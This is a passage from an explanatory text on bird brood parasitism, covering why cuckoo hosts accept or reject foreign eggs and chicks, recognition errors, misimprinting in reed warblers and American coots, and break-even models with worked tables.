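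The break-even rate also depends on the other terms. If the cuckoo's eggs are a better match and the first host finds only 35% of them, that host's break-even rate rises from 12.5% to 22%. *L* is larger if a mistaken host deserts the whole clutch than if it throws out one egg. *G* is largest for parasites that destroy the entire brood, so hosts of the common cuckoo should start to reject at a lower parasitism rate than hosts whose young can survive beside the parasite.

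In practice *h* and *f* move together, because both depend on the threshold. The table below shows this for another invented host, which scores each egg for oddness. The scores average 0 for its own eggs and 2 for the cuckoo's, and each set follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The clutch has four eggs, a correct rejection saves three young, and a nest with a false rejection loses one. The last three columns give the young gained or lost per 100 nests, compared with a host that accepts every egg.

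| Rejects eggs that score above | Foreign eggs rejected | Unparasitised nests with a false rejection | Break-even parasitism rate | Result at 6% parasitism | Result at 20% | Result at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (strict) | 84% | 50% | 16.5% | −32 | +11 | +101 |
| 2 (middle) | 50% | 9% | 5.5% | +1 | +23 | +71 |
| 3 (lenient) | 16% | 0.5% | 1.1% | +2 | +9 | +24 |

At 6% parasitism, the lenient threshold is the best of the three, even though the host then accepts 84% of cuckoo eggs. The middle threshold is best at 20%, and the strict one at 50%. When parasitism is rare, a bird that can reject foreign eggs may therefore do best by keeping most of them, though it would still throw out an egg that looked nothing like its own.

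### Reed warblers and well-matched eggs

Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik (1996) report in *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism determine whether reed warblers should accept* that reed warblers with a well-matched foreign egg in the nest sometimes mistakenly reject one or more of their own eggs and keep the foreign one. Davies and colleagues used signal detection theory to analyse the birds' decisions.

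Anna Lindholm, who studied reed warblers at four British sites, calculated how rare mistakes must be for rejection to benefit the host in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* (1999). She took her values from the earlier experiments at Wicken Fen, where warblers rejected 19% of well-matched cuckoo eggs and broke an average of 0.3 of their own eggs per rejection. The cuckoo has already taken one egg from a clutch of four, so a correct rejection saves 2.7 eggs. In the notation above, *h* is 0.19, *G* is 2.7 and *L* is 1.

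Lindholm found that at a parasitism rate of 1%, a warbler does better to accept if it makes a false rejection in more than 0.52% of unparasitised nests, or about one in 190. The same equation gives a limit of 3.3% at the British average parasitism rate of 6%, and about 5% at Wicken Fen, where cuckoos parasitised 9% of 809 nests. The limits are low because a warbler that finds only a fifth of the cuckoo's eggs gains little from looking for them.

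This fits how the warblers behave. They keep most real cuckoo eggs, but they reject well-matched eggs much more often after seeing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. When a warbler has seen a cuckoo there, the chance of a foreign egg is probably far above 6%.

### Why young breeders accept more

If hosts accept eggs to avoid mistakes, acceptance should be most common among the birds that know their own eggs least well. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, found this pattern in great reed warblers near Nagano in central Japan. (Biologists now class these birds as a separate species, the oriental reed warbler.) They recorded the response to a real cuckoo egg at 65 nests, including 14 where they had added the egg themselves. The warblers kept the egg at 26 nests and rejected it at 39.

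Most of the acceptances came in the middle of the season. Birds that began laying before 7 June rejected 87% of cuckoo eggs, and birds that began in the next three weeks rejected only 30%. The birds at all eight of the latest nests rejected the cuckoo egg. Yearlings tend to start breeding later than older birds, and many can be recognized by ragged tail feathers left from their juvenile plumage. Thirteen of 19 females with such feathers accepted the cuckoo egg, compared with 9 of 30 without them. The latest nests probably belonged mainly to birds on a second attempt, which would explain why rejection rose again.

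Lotem and colleagues proposed that a young female has to learn what her eggs look like, and that learning too fast is risky. If she took her first egg as the standard, she might throw out the second for being slightly darker. She does better to watch a whole clutch, or more than one, before she rejects any egg outside the range she has seen. But a cuckoo egg laid during this period may become part of what she tolerates, possibly for life.

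The same team tested this idea in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution* (1995). They first showed that nearly all the warblers could reject an egg if it looked odd enough. The birds rejected 62% of real cuckoo eggs, 74% of model cuckoo eggs, 79% of warbler eggs painted light brown, and 31 of 33 warbler eggs painted dark brown. Each bird may therefore have its own threshold for how odd an egg must look before it rejects it, and cuckoo eggs may look odd enough to some birds but not to others. A population that rejects about 60% of cuckoo eggs need not be the mixture of birds with and without a gene for rejection that the lag account suggests.

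The next experiment varied how much the birds saw of their own eggs. In the first group of nests, the researchers swapped a single egg for a dark brown one on the fifth morning of laying. In the second, they swapped every egg for a dark brown one soon after the female laid it, and later returned one original egg to any female that was incubating the brown clutch. Early-season females, who were mostly experienced, rejected the brown eggs at 19 of 19 nests in the first group and 18 of 19 in the second. Mid-season females rejected them at 12 of 13 nests in the first group but only 10 of 17 in the second. Young birds that had hardly seen their own eggs were more likely to accept the wrong ones.

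In a third experiment, the researchers took the eggs of some mid-season females after six days of incubation, which made them nest again. When a light brown egg was added to the new clutch, 20 of 22 females rejected it, compared with 22 of 32 mid-season females tested at their first nest. Early-season females rejected the egg equally often at both nests. The young birds could have improved because they were older, not because they had learned, but age cannot explain the result with the brown clutches, where both groups were at the same stage.

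If young females simply learned whatever eggs they saw in their nests, those that had seen only brown eggs should have rejected their own egg when the researchers put it back, but none did. Lotem and colleagues point out that the females had seen each of their eggs briefly before the swap, and that birds may be born with some preference for eggs of roughly the right kind. Either would keep a host from fully learning the wrong egg. Learning to recognise chicks is riskier, because an evicting parasite leaves none of the host's own young to learn from.

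Slow learning is worthwhile only if clutches vary enough to mislead a bird that learns quickly. Observers who did not know the purpose of the study graded photographs of 202 clutches by how much the eggs differed in shade. About a fifth of the clutches scored above 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Such clutches were more common among females with juvenile feathers (10 of 24) than among those without (7 of 40). Some warblers also threw out painted eggs that differed from the rest of the clutch no more than eggs do in other females' natural clutches. However, among mid-season birds tested with a light brown egg, those that rejected it had more variable clutches than those that accepted it, which the researchers called puzzling.

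Lotem and colleagues then asked how often a warbler would have to make mistakes for accepting to be better. Nests that kept a cuckoo egg produced no warbler young. Where the birds or the researchers removed the egg, 14 of 21 nests succeeded, with about three young in each, compared with about four in successful nests that nobody had touched. The break-even error rates for a clutch of four or five eggs were:

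| Parasitism rate | Error rate above which accepting is better |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 3–4% |
| 5% | 14–18% |
| 20% | 43–50% |

These limits are several times higher than Lindholm's for reed warblers. The main reason is that the Japanese model assumes a rejecter finds the cuckoo egg whenever it makes no error, whereas Lindholm's warblers find one in five cuckoo eggs. How much error a host can tolerate therefore depends on how good the cuckoo's mimicry is.

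At the Japanese site, cuckoos parasitised about 20% of nests in two of the three years and 8% in the third. Acceptance would be the better strategy there only if a young bird that tried to reject cuckoo eggs made a mistake at between a fifth and a half of its nests. Lotem and colleagues argue against using the local rate, because cuckoos had been at the site for 30 years at most and the rate across Japan is probably between 1% and 6%. They did not claim to have shown that the warblers' behaviour was the best possible, since they could not measure how often a young bird that tried to reject would make a mistake.

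### How often hosts reject their own eggs

False rejections are hard to count. When an egg disappears from an unparasitised nest, its parents may have thrown it out, but a predator may have taken it, or a parent may have knocked it out by accident. Counts of missing eggs therefore give only an upper limit. For the Japanese warblers, Lotem and colleagues put the limit at 14% of nests for mistaken ejections and 5% for mistaken desertions. The only clear case they saw was a warbler egg, slightly darker than the others, that its parents had buried in the nest lining.

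In the widest survey, *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts* (2016), Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues collected records from eight populations of seven European species, all of which the common cuckoo uses as hosts to some extent. Fieldworkers had numbered the eggs with ink as they were laid and checked the nests daily until the sixth day of incubation. They counted only nests that lost a single egg, because a predator is more likely to be responsible when several disappear at once.

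Losses were highest in great reed warblers and reed warblers, at 7% to 7.4%. In the other species, eggs disappeared from fewer than 1% of nests. Stokke and colleagues then treated every missing egg as a mistake by a parent and calculated the break-even parasitism rate. For hosts of an evicting parasite, their formula reduces to

*p*\* = *E* / (*F* − 1)

where *F* is the clutch size and *E* is the number of eggs that a rejecting pair loses through its own mistakes. Since only rejecters make such mistakes, *E* is larger if a smaller share of the population is able to reject, so they worked out the result for several possible shares.

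The break-even rate, *p*\*, was between 0 and 1.2% for most populations and at most 7.7% for great reed warblers. In seven of the eight populations, the observed parasitism rate was at least as high as the break-even rate, so rejecting eggs should benefit the host. The exception was the reed warbler in Spain. Cuckoos parasitised 2% of its nests, and the break-even rate was 2.9% if every warbler was able to reject and as high as 23.3% if few were. Stokke and colleagues concluded that recognition errors probably matter little in most hosts.

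Hosts can also damage their own eggs when ejecting a foreign one, but this loss too seems to be minor. In Japan the warblers broke an egg in 12% of their attempts to eject a real cuckoo egg, and each time they deserted the nest. When they succeeded in ejecting the foreign egg, they also lost one of their own in 2 of 57 cases. Most birds that lose a nest build another, so deserting means a delay and a slightly smaller clutch, not the loss of the whole season. Reed warblers do more damage, at 0.3 eggs per rejection. But such damage happens mainly in parasitised nests, so it reduces *G*. If *G* falls from 3 to 2.7 in the first invented example, the break-even rate rises only from 12.5% to 13.7%.

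These low counts are weaker evidence against the equilibrium account than they seem, because they come from hosts at their current thresholds, and a lenient threshold produces few mistakes. The lenient host in the earlier table makes a false rejection in 0.5% of its unparasitised nests, and would do so in 9% if it moved to the middle threshold. That higher rate makes it better to stay lenient, but nobody can measure it while the host does so. The same problem arises with the young warblers in Japan, which make few mistakes because they seldom try to reject.

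This reply works only where host and cuckoo eggs overlap in appearance. The dunnock's eggs look so unlike the cuckoo's that a rejection threshold could exclude the cuckoo's egg and hardly ever the dunnock's own, so the risk of mistakes poorly explains why dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs. Similarly, the corn bunting lost almost none of its own eggs at the Bulgarian site in the survey, and other work puts its parasitism rate at 9% and its rejection of badly matched eggs at only 46%. For these two hosts, lag or some other disadvantage of rejecting eggs remains the better candidate.

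### Hosts that go on rejecting without parasites

If false rejections reduce breeding success, rejection should fade once the parasites are gone, but most grackles have kept it, and so have several other hosts. The green-backed tit, which nests in holes, has no recorded cuckoo parasitism. Ye and Yang (2026), in *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, put plain white eggs into its nests in south-western China. Once incubation had begun, the tits rejected the egg at 15 of 16 nests in one experiment and 12 of 13 in another. The three bunting species mentioned earlier rejected 77% to 100% of model eggs, although cuckoos or other parasites used only 0.45% to 4% of their nests. *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos* also cites the red-billed leiothrix, an Asian songbird that still strongly rejects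 foreign eggs about 150 years after people took it to Hawaii.

The Hawaiian case can be used to estimate roughly how many young rejecters could lose through mistakes. Suppose that 99% of the first birds had an inherited tendency to reject, that a generation lasts 18 months and that a clutch has four eggs. If rejecters lost an egg by mistake in 30% of their nests, they would raise 7.5% fewer young than accepters, and after 100 generations only about 4% of the birds would still reject. If they lost an egg in 3% of nests, about 98% would still reject. False rejections therefore cannot be very common in the leiothrix, but an error rate of a few per cent remains possible. An error rate that low would favour acceptance only where cuckoos were rare.

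Rejection may also persist for other reasons. Stokke and colleagues note that a host which quickly throws out every cuckoo egg will seem to have no parasites. Cuckoos are thought to use chaffinches very rarely, yet 325 of the 58,000 European records of cuckoo parasitism in one collection come from chaffinch nests. Where the break-even rate is close to zero, a few such eggs are enough to favour rejection. Rejecters may also move in from places where cuckoos are common, or rejection may protect against females of the host's own species that lay in their neighbours' nests. That last explanation does not apply to the green-backed tit, which accepts other tits' eggs. Its rejection threshold probably lies well outside the range of its own eggs, where maintaining the threshold would do the bird almost no harm.

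### Adjusting rejection to the risk

The best threshold changes with the parasitism rate, so a host that could judge the local risk would do better than one with a fixed threshold. Reed warblers at Wicken Fen seem to have changed theirs. In a 1998 study cited by Ye and Yang, Michael Brooke and colleagues found that the warblers' rejection of model eggs fell from 75% to 25% in 12 years as cuckoos became scarcer.

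Selection against mistakes could hardly have worked so fast. If the tendency to reject were inherited and warblers bred at one year old, rejecters would have had to raise about 17% fewer young than accepters every year. With a clutch of four, this means losing an egg by mistake in about two-thirds of nests, and the surveys found far fewer such losses. It is much more likely that individual warblers had become more tolerant.

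Lindholm's comparison of four British sites supports this. Cuckoos parasitised none of 329 nests at Llangorse Lake and none of 119 at Oxwich Marsh, both in Wales. They parasitised 0.3% of 327 nests at Pannel Valley and 9% at Wicken Fen. Reed warblers rejected more model eggs where parasitism was higher. The sites lie within about 300 km of each other, and young reed warblers in Britain settle nearly 50 km from their birthplace on average, so large genetic differences between the sites are unlikely.

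The tolerant warblers could recognise foreign eggs. Lindholm watched birds at Llangorse Lake and Pannel Valley peck hard at a model egg, up to 100 times in half an hour, but often keep it. Birds that pecked a model at Wicken Fen went on to reject it. She also painted one of the warblers' own eggs brown, so that it looked odd but was easy to break. The Llangorse birds rejected the painted egg more often than the hard models, and about as often as Wicken Fen birds did. A host that accepts an egg in an experiment may therefore still be able to tell it from its own.

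It is less clear how the warblers judge the risk. A stuffed cuckoo on the nest increased rejection at Wicken Fen, but not at Llangorse Lake or Pannel Valley. A season of stuffed cuckoos and recorded calls at Llangorse did not increase it either. Lindholm also released 35 Wicken Fen warblers at Llangorse to see whether they would adopt the local habit, but she found only two of their nests. Both pairs accepted the model egg, but two nests are too few to support a conclusion. The best natural evidence is that rejection at Wicken Fen declines towards the end of the season, when cuckoos stop laying, but does not decline at the two sites without parasitism that she tested.

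Reed warblers benefit from flexibility because cuckoos come and go. British reed beds are small and scattered, and one the size of Llangorse would support about five female cuckoos. Lindholm simulated cuckoo populations that began with a single female, and half died out within five years. A warbler cannot know whether its reed bed will have cuckoos next summer, so any fixed threshold would be wrong in some years.

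A more direct cue is a foreign egg in the nest. The grey bushchat, a small songbird that lays blue eggs, is a common cuckoo host in Yunnan in south-western China. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* reports that bushchats rejected a blue model egg at only one of 18 nests. Another 11 pairs first rejected a plain white egg. When then given the blue model, six of these pairs rejected it. A tighter threshold would produce this result, but so might the extra time these pairs had to look at their clutch, because they saw the blue egg later in incubation than the first group. No group saw only the blue egg at that later stage, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

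Some changes in rejection have nothing to do with the risk of parasitism. Green-backed tits rejected no foreign eggs while they were still laying, which is when cuckoos usually lay in their nests. During those days the female covers her clutch with moss, probably to hide it from predators, so she cannot see the foreign egg. She rejects it after she uncovers the clutch to incubate.

Even heavily parasitised hosts do not reject every egg that might be foreign. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, tested warblers in north-eastern China, where cuckoos parasitise between a third and two-thirds of the species' nests. The birds rejected most plain white budgerigar eggs and most budgerigar eggs with painted spots, but accepted all 30 eggs from other oriental reed warblers. Yan and colleagues suggest that the warblers may keep such eggs because the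 risk of rejecting their own is too great. This explains acceptance in nests that already held a clutch better than in the ten nests that received the foreign warbler egg before the owner had laid, since she had no egg of her own to lose. Either the birds cannot tell one warbler's eggs from another's, or they apply the same rejection threshold whether or not they have started to lay.

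## Why learning to recognise chicks can cost more than it saves

Young oriental reed warblers in Japan seem to learn what their eggs look like from the first clutch they lay. Arnon Lotem, who led the research on this, argued in *Nature* in 1993 that hosts of the common cuckoo probably would not benefit from learning to recognise their chicks in the same way. A parent that learned from a nest containing only a cuckoo would mistake the cuckoo for its own young and reject its real chicks in later years. Biologists call this mistake misimprinting.

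### What a first-time breeder learns

In Lotem's model, a bird breeding for the first time cannot yet tell its own eggs or chicks from others. It accepts whatever is in its first nest, learns what that looks like, and later rejects anything different.

Learning from the first clutch works well for eggs. If a cuckoo lays in a host's first nest, the clutch still contains several of the host's own eggs, so the host learns both kinds. In later years it accepts its own eggs and any cuckoo eggs like the one it saw, which leaves it no worse off than a host that never rejects anything. Peter Ryan, writing in Africa – Birds & Birding, adds that parasites rarely lay before the host has laid its first egg, so a new breeder nearly always has an egg of its own to learn from.

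Learning to recognise chicks differs from learning to recognise eggs because the cuckoo chick throws everything else out of the nest. A first-time parent with a cuckoo in its nest sees only that chick and learns that its own young look like it. When its own chicks hatch the next year, the parent rejects them because they look different. If it learns only once, it will keep rejecting its own chicks for the rest of its life.

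The mistakes with eggs described earlier mostly have a different cause from misimprinting. *How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* (2020) distinguishes perceptual error, in which an animal cannot tell two things apart, from template error, in which it compares them with the wrong model. A warbler that throws out its own darkest egg has made a perceptual error, and would make fewer such errors if the cuckoo's eggs looked less like its own. Misimprinting is a template error, and a more obvious difference between the chicks does not prevent it. A misimprinted parent will reject its own young more reliably the less they resemble the cuckoo. Lotem's argument can therefore apply even to a chick as conspicuous as the common cuckoo's.

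Template errors can also occur with eggs. In parrotbills, small Asian songbirds that the common cuckoo parasitises, different females lay eggs of different colours. *Sex roles in egg recognition and egg polymorphism in avian brood parasitism* (2012) points out that a male might learn the colour of his first mate's eggs, later pair with a female that lays another colour, and reject his own clutch.

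### Counting the gain and the loss

In a simplified version of the argument, let *p* be the parasitism rate, as before. Let *b* now be the number of young a pair raises from an unparasitised nest, and *r* the number of young a host saves by rejecting a cuckoo chick. A learner follows the rule above, while an accepter keeps every chick. Neither rejects any chicks in its first nest, so they do equally well there and only later nests matter to the comparison.

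Suppose *b* is 3, *r* is 1 and *p* is 10%. The table shows every combination of a first nest and one later nest.

| In the first nest | In the later nest | Chance | Accepter's later result | Learner's later result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own brood | Own brood | 81% | 3 | 3 |
| Own brood | Cuckoo | 9% | 0 | 1 |
| Cuckoo | Own brood | 9% | 3 | 0 |
| Cuckoo | Cuckoo | 1% | 0 | 0 |

On average the accepter gets 2.7 young from a later nest and the learner 2.52, so learning costs 0.18 of a chick per attempt. In general, the learner's gain over the accepter is

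*p*(1 − *p*)*r* − *p*(1 − *p*)*b* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *b*)

The parasitism rate changes how much a host gains or loses overall by learning, but not whether it gains or loses. A learner gains when its first nest has no cuckoo and a later one does, and loses when the cuckoo comes first. These two sequences are equally likely at any parasitism rate, so learning benefits the host overall only if *r* is greater than *b*. Lotem likewise concluded that hosts like those of the common cuckoo lose more by misimprinting than they gain by learning correctly.

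A high enough parasitism rate will make rejecting eggs worthwhile, because a host's rate of mistakes in unparasitised nests need not rise with the number of cuckoos. With chick recognition, however, more hosts misimprint on a cuckoo chick as cuckoos become more common. In the example, the learner's loss grows from 0.18 of a chick at 10% parasitism to 0.5 at 50%.

Once the host's brood is dead, *r* will normally be smaller than *b*, because the pair gains only a chance to nest again. If one pair in three has time to nest again and raises a normal brood, *r* is 1. Even if every pair did so, *r* would only equal *b*.

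A host that avoids feeding a cuckoo for five weeks might also be more likely to survive, but the difference would have to be very large for *r* to exceed *b*. Suppose adults have a 50% chance of surviving each winter and raise three young a season. A bird that survives the coming winter can then expect, on average, two more seasons and six more young. If nesting again is worth one chick, *r* exceeds *b* only if raising a cuckoo cuts a parent's chance of survival from 50% to less than 17%. A misimprinted parent also avoids work when it rejects its own brood, but it gains little from surviving because it will reject its next brood as well.

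### Would a slower learner do better?

This result depends on the bird learning what its young look like from a single brood. A bird could instead accept every chick in its first two broods, and afterwards reject only chicks unlike any it has seen. At 10% parasitism, 81% of such birds see only their own young in those two broods and can reject cuckoos from then on. The 18% that see one brood of each kind accept both for life, so they do no worse than birds that accept every chick. Only 1% see two cuckoos, learn to recognise only cuckoo chicks, and later reject their own young.

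The slower learner's gain in each later nest is

*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *p*)*r* − *pb*]

which is positive whenever *p* is less than *r* / (*r* + *b*), or 25% in this example. The table below compares it with the bird that learns from one brood, and with one that learns its eggs from its first clutch. For eggs, it assumes that the cuckoo has removed one egg of four, so that rejecting hers saves three-quarters of a brood, or 2.25 young.

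| Parasitism rate | Learns chicks from one brood | Learns chicks from two broods | Learns eggs from one clutch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | −0.11 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| 10% | −0.18 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 20% | −0.32 | +0.03 | +0.36 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.56 |

Misimprinting therefore does not rule out every way of learning to recognise chicks, but the remaining ways bring very little benefit. At the British average parasitism rate of 6%, a host that learns more slowly gains 0.04 of a chick per nest, and only from its third brood onwards, which many small songbirds do not live to raise. If it also rejected its own brood through ordinary error in 2% of unparasitised nests, the gain would disappear. A trait with such a small advantage would also spread very slowly, so lag could explain why a host lacks it even where it would be beneficial.

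### Parasites that grow up beside the host's young

A first-time parent whose nest holds both its own chicks and a parasite's can learn to recognise both as its own, as it can with eggs. If it does, it will accept parasitic chicks in later years but will not reject its own brood. Lotem's model therefore predicts that hosts should learn to reject chicks mainly where parasitic chicks share the nest with the host's own, and he noted that most of the cases then known fit this pattern.

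The host's young do not always survive long beside a parasite, however. Let *g* be the number of young a host saves by removing the parasite, and *q* the share of parasitised nests in which no host chick lives long enough for its parents to learn from it. If parasitism is rare enough to ignore birds that meet a parasite in both nests, the learner's gain is about

*p*(1 − *p*)(*g* − *qb*)

When *q* is 1, as it is with an evicting cuckoo, this is the earlier formula with *g* in place of *r*. When *q* is 0, learning does the host no harm. If hosts lose one chick from a brood of three to a cowbird, learning is worthwhile as long as fewer than about a third of parasitised nests lose all their own young. A more harmful parasite makes rejection more valuable but also makes misimprinting more likely.

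Lawes and Marthews (2003), in *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts of nonevicting avian brood parasites be favored?*, developed a fuller model for hosts that imprint on their first brood. They found that recognising chicks benefits cowbird hosts only if few host young survive beside the parasite, parasitism is common and clutches are large. These conditions seldom occur together. In most hosts, the parasite does too little damage for the benefit of removing it to outweigh the drawbacks of recognition and mistaken rejection. Even parents that have imprinted correctly can reject their own chicks by mistake in any unparasitised nest, which would explain why the parasitism rate matters here but not in the simplified formula. If a learner loses an average of 0.1 of a chick to such mistakes in each unparasitised nest, and removing a cowbird saves one chick, learning is beneficial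 only above about 9% parasitism, even with no misimprinting.

Hosts of nest-sharing parasites can therefore be in equilibrium too, but for a different reason from cuckoo hosts. Misimprinting is less of a danger to them, but they also lose fewer of their own young by accepting the parasite.

The appearance of some parasitic chicks suggests that hosts have discriminated against chicks that looked unlike their own. Davies describes how *Vidua* finch chicks, which grow up among the young of other finches, mimic the colours and patterns inside the host nestlings' mouths. But resemblance alone is weak evidence that hosts reject chicks, because a parasite may look like its host's young for reasons unrelated to parasitism (Grim 2011, *Ejecting chick cheats*).

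### American coots and their first-hatched chicks

The best direct test of misimprinting comes from the American coot, a common marsh bird that raises its own young but often lays a few extra eggs in its neighbours' nests. The parasitic chicks therefore look much like the host's own. Science News' *Careful Coots* reports that the biologist Bruce Lyon and his assistants watched more than 400 nests in British Columbia and found that other coots had laid in 41% of them. UC Santa Cruz's *Soap opera in the marsh* reports that about half the chicks in a brood starve in a typical year, so a foreign chick that survives takes the place of one of the hosts' own.

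Lyon and his student Dai Shizuka had moved coot chicks between nests to study how coots match brood size to the food supply. The fostered chicks survived poorly, as if the parents recognised them. But when they repeated the experiment with a much larger sample, they found no evidence of recognition, Lyon recalled in Why Evolution Is True's *Readers’ wildlife photos (with more science)* (2017). Their long-term observations suggested that hatching order mattered. Science News' *For coots, hatching order is crucial ID* reported that coots seemed to follow a "here first" rule, treating the chicks that hatch first as their own.

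Shizuka and Lyon (2010), in *Coots Use Hatch Order to Learn to Recognize and Reject Conspecific Brood Parasitic Chicks*, describe experiments that controlled which chicks coot parents received first. The researchers took eggs from nests just before they hatched, put each in its own mesh pouch in an incubator, and tagged the chicks to record which egg each came from. They returned the chicks within a day of hatching. Some parents received only their own chicks on the first day, and others received only foreign ones. On every later day, both groups received their own and foreign chicks in pairs of the same age. The foreign chicks in each nest were siblings from one other clutch. Observers in floating hides then followed the broods for at least 20 days after the researchers returned the last chick.

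Parents whose first chicks were their own favoured their own later chicks over foreign ones, while parents whose first chicks were foreign favoured the later foreign chicks and drove off their own. The later chicks arrived in pairs of equal age, so late hatching cannot explain why one fared worse than the other. Weakness in the foreign chicks cannot explain it either, because they did better when they were siblings of the first arrivals. The parents must have learned some trait of the first chicks that their siblings shared, but the researchers did not know whether it was smell, sound or appearance.

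Coots rarely make this mistake in nature. They lay about nine eggs, which hatch over three to ten days, and other coots add eggs only to nests that already contain some. The first three chicks to hatch are typically the host's own, so a host that learns from them what its chicks look like is usually right.

Hosts of cuckoos and cowbirds cannot rely on hatching order to recognise their own chicks, because the parasite often hatches first. If a crow with a great spotted cuckoo in its nest used the first chick to hatch as its reference, as coots do, it would usually pick the cuckoo and attack its own young.

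Unlike the birds in Lotem's model, coots also learn to recognise their chicks afresh each year, so after a mistake they lose one season's brood instead of every later one. Relearning every year would not help a reed warbler. It would learn the cuckoo in a parasitised nest and its own chicks in any other, so it would never reject either. Learning from each new brood is useful only when the reference chick and the parasite are in the nest together. In the models in *How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring*, differences in breeding success did not fully explain why coots learn again every year.

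The experiments showed that a wild bird can learn to recognise the wrong chicks as its own and therefore reject its real offspring. UC Santa Cruz describes them as indirect support for Lotem's argument, because they did not show that this danger has kept cuckoo hosts from evolving recognition.

### Does recognition have to be learned?

Grim calls Lotem's model elegant and influential but objects to its central assumption that a first-time breeder cannot reject a parasite because it has not yet learned what its own young look like. First-year birds of many host species reject foreign eggs, and most studies have found no effect of a female's age on how well she recognises them. The young warblers in Japan appear to be an exception. Grim also thinks the model is unlikely to apply to species that reject nearly every foreign egg, since even their inexperienced birds seem to reject them.

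This evidence concerns eggs, and a bird that hatches with some idea of what its eggs look like may not have any idea of what its chicks look like. Grim also cites the few studies of how experience affects chick rejection, and he thinks their results do not fit misimprinting in the hosts studied so far. However, those hosts do reject chicks, so they have already overcome whatever stops other hosts from doing so. The studies can therefore show that misimprinting is not an obstacle for every host, but they cannot rule it out in the reed warbler.

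A bird with an inborn template for its own chicks cannot mistakenly learn to accept a cuckoo chick as its own, and Lotem accepted that his model does not cover unlearned recognition. Some field observations suggest that parents need not learn from their current brood. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* reports that the fan-tailed gerygone, a small songbird of the south-west Pacific, sometimes removes a cuckoo chick before any of its own eggs have hatched. The parents must be comparing the chick with a template they already have, though they could have learned it from an earlier brood.

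Hosts can also defend themselves without recognising the chick. *A recognition-free mechanism for reliable rejection of brood parasites* (2007) proposes that parents could desert any brood that stays in the nest longer than their own young normally would. Since a cuckoo stays in a reed warbler's nest about a week longer than the warbler's own young, a time limit between the two would lead parents to desert the cuckoo but not their own brood. In *Nestling discrimination without recognition* (2003), Grim, Kleven and Mikulica reported that reed warblers deserted about 15% of cuckoo chicks, which qualifies Davies's earlier statement that such hosts never reject one. This rule saves less than early recognition would, because the parents have already fed the cuckoo for two weeks. But it involves no learning, so misimprinting cannot make it harmful.

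Grim doubts, too, that biologists had established how rare chick rejection is before trying to explain it. *Equal rights for chick brood parasites* (Grim 2007) reviewed 73 field studies of the common cuckoo published between 1985 and 2005. Researchers had tested 54 host species with parasitic eggs, but had studied how only five respond to parasitic chicks. Of 16 studies that dealt with cuckoo chicks, only two were designed to find out whether hosts discriminate against them. Testing chicks is harder, since researchers cannot use painted models and a host may take two weeks to respond. Grim also attributes the lack of studies to the belief, supported by theory such as Lotem's, that chick rejection should not evolve, which gave researchers little reason to look for it.

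Lotem's argument still holds for hosts of evicting parasites if they would have to learn to recognise their young from their first brood. For these hosts, neither more parasitism nor more time to evolve would make learning worthwhile. The argument does not explain why they also lack an inborn template for recognising their chicks. Evolutionary lag is one possible explanation, since the necessary mutations may never have arisen.

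An inborn template could also be too inaccurate to benefit hosts. If *b* is 3, *r* is 1 and 6% of nests are parasitised, a template that always detected a cuckoo would benefit hosts only if they mistakenly rejected their own brood in fewer than about one in 47 unparasitised nests. To be that accurate, the template would have to fit the host's own chicks from hatching, when they are naked and blind, until they are feathered and ready to leave the nest.

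## Other reasons acceptance can last: rare encounters, retaliation and low costs

For a host with an inborn template, the limit of one mistaken rejection in 47 unparasitised nests assumes that the host keeps every cuckoo egg and so ends up with a cuckoo chick in every parasitised nest. A host that throws out cuckoo eggs meets fewer cuckoo chicks, so it gains less from a defence against them.

### Egg rejecters seldom meet a cuckoo chick

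Suppose that cuckoos parasitise 10% of nests and the host rejects no eggs. Rejecting a cuckoo chick gains the host one young, and rejecting its own brood by mistake loses it three. By the break-even formula, rejecting chicks pays if the host makes this mistake in fewer than 3.7% of the nests that hold its own brood:

(0.10 × 1) / (0.90 × 3) = 0.037

Now suppose that the host first rejects 80% of cuckoo eggs. Only 2% of its nests then hold a cuckoo chick and 98% hold its own brood, so the limit falls to about 0.7%:

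(0.02 × 1) / (0.98 × 3) = 0.0068

If a host mistook its own brood for a cuckoo in 2% of nests, rejecting chicks would benefit it in the first case and harm it in the second.

Grim proposed in 2006 that weak selection of this kind is the most likely general reason why so few hosts reject chicks. He doubted that hosts lack the means, because nearly all birds, including hosts, have mental and behavioural abilities they could use to discriminate against foreign chicks. His proposal extends what Richard Dawkins in 1982 called the rare-enemy effect. Any defence has drawbacks, so an animal may do better without a defence against an enemy it hardly ever meets. A host that rejects cuckoo eggs makes the cuckoo chick what Grim calls an even "rarer" enemy.

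Planqué, Britton and colleagues (2002) reached a similar conclusion in *The adaptiveness of defence strategies against Cuckoo parasitism*, which modelled competition among hosts that reject eggs, chicks, both or neither. Egg rejecters generally did better than chick rejecters, because removing a cuckoo egg saves more young than removing a cuckoo chick. The table illustrates this with invented figures. It assumes that cuckoos parasitise 10% of nests and that an unparasitised pair raises three young from four eggs. Egg rejecters find 80% of cuckoo eggs, saving 2.25 young each time, but lose one of their own eggs by mistake in 3% of unparasitised nests. Chick rejecters always find the cuckoo chick, saving one young, but reject their own brood in 2% of nests.

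| What the host rejects | Average young per nest |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.70 |
| Chicks only | 2.75 |
| Eggs and chicks | 2.82 |
| Eggs only | 2.86 |

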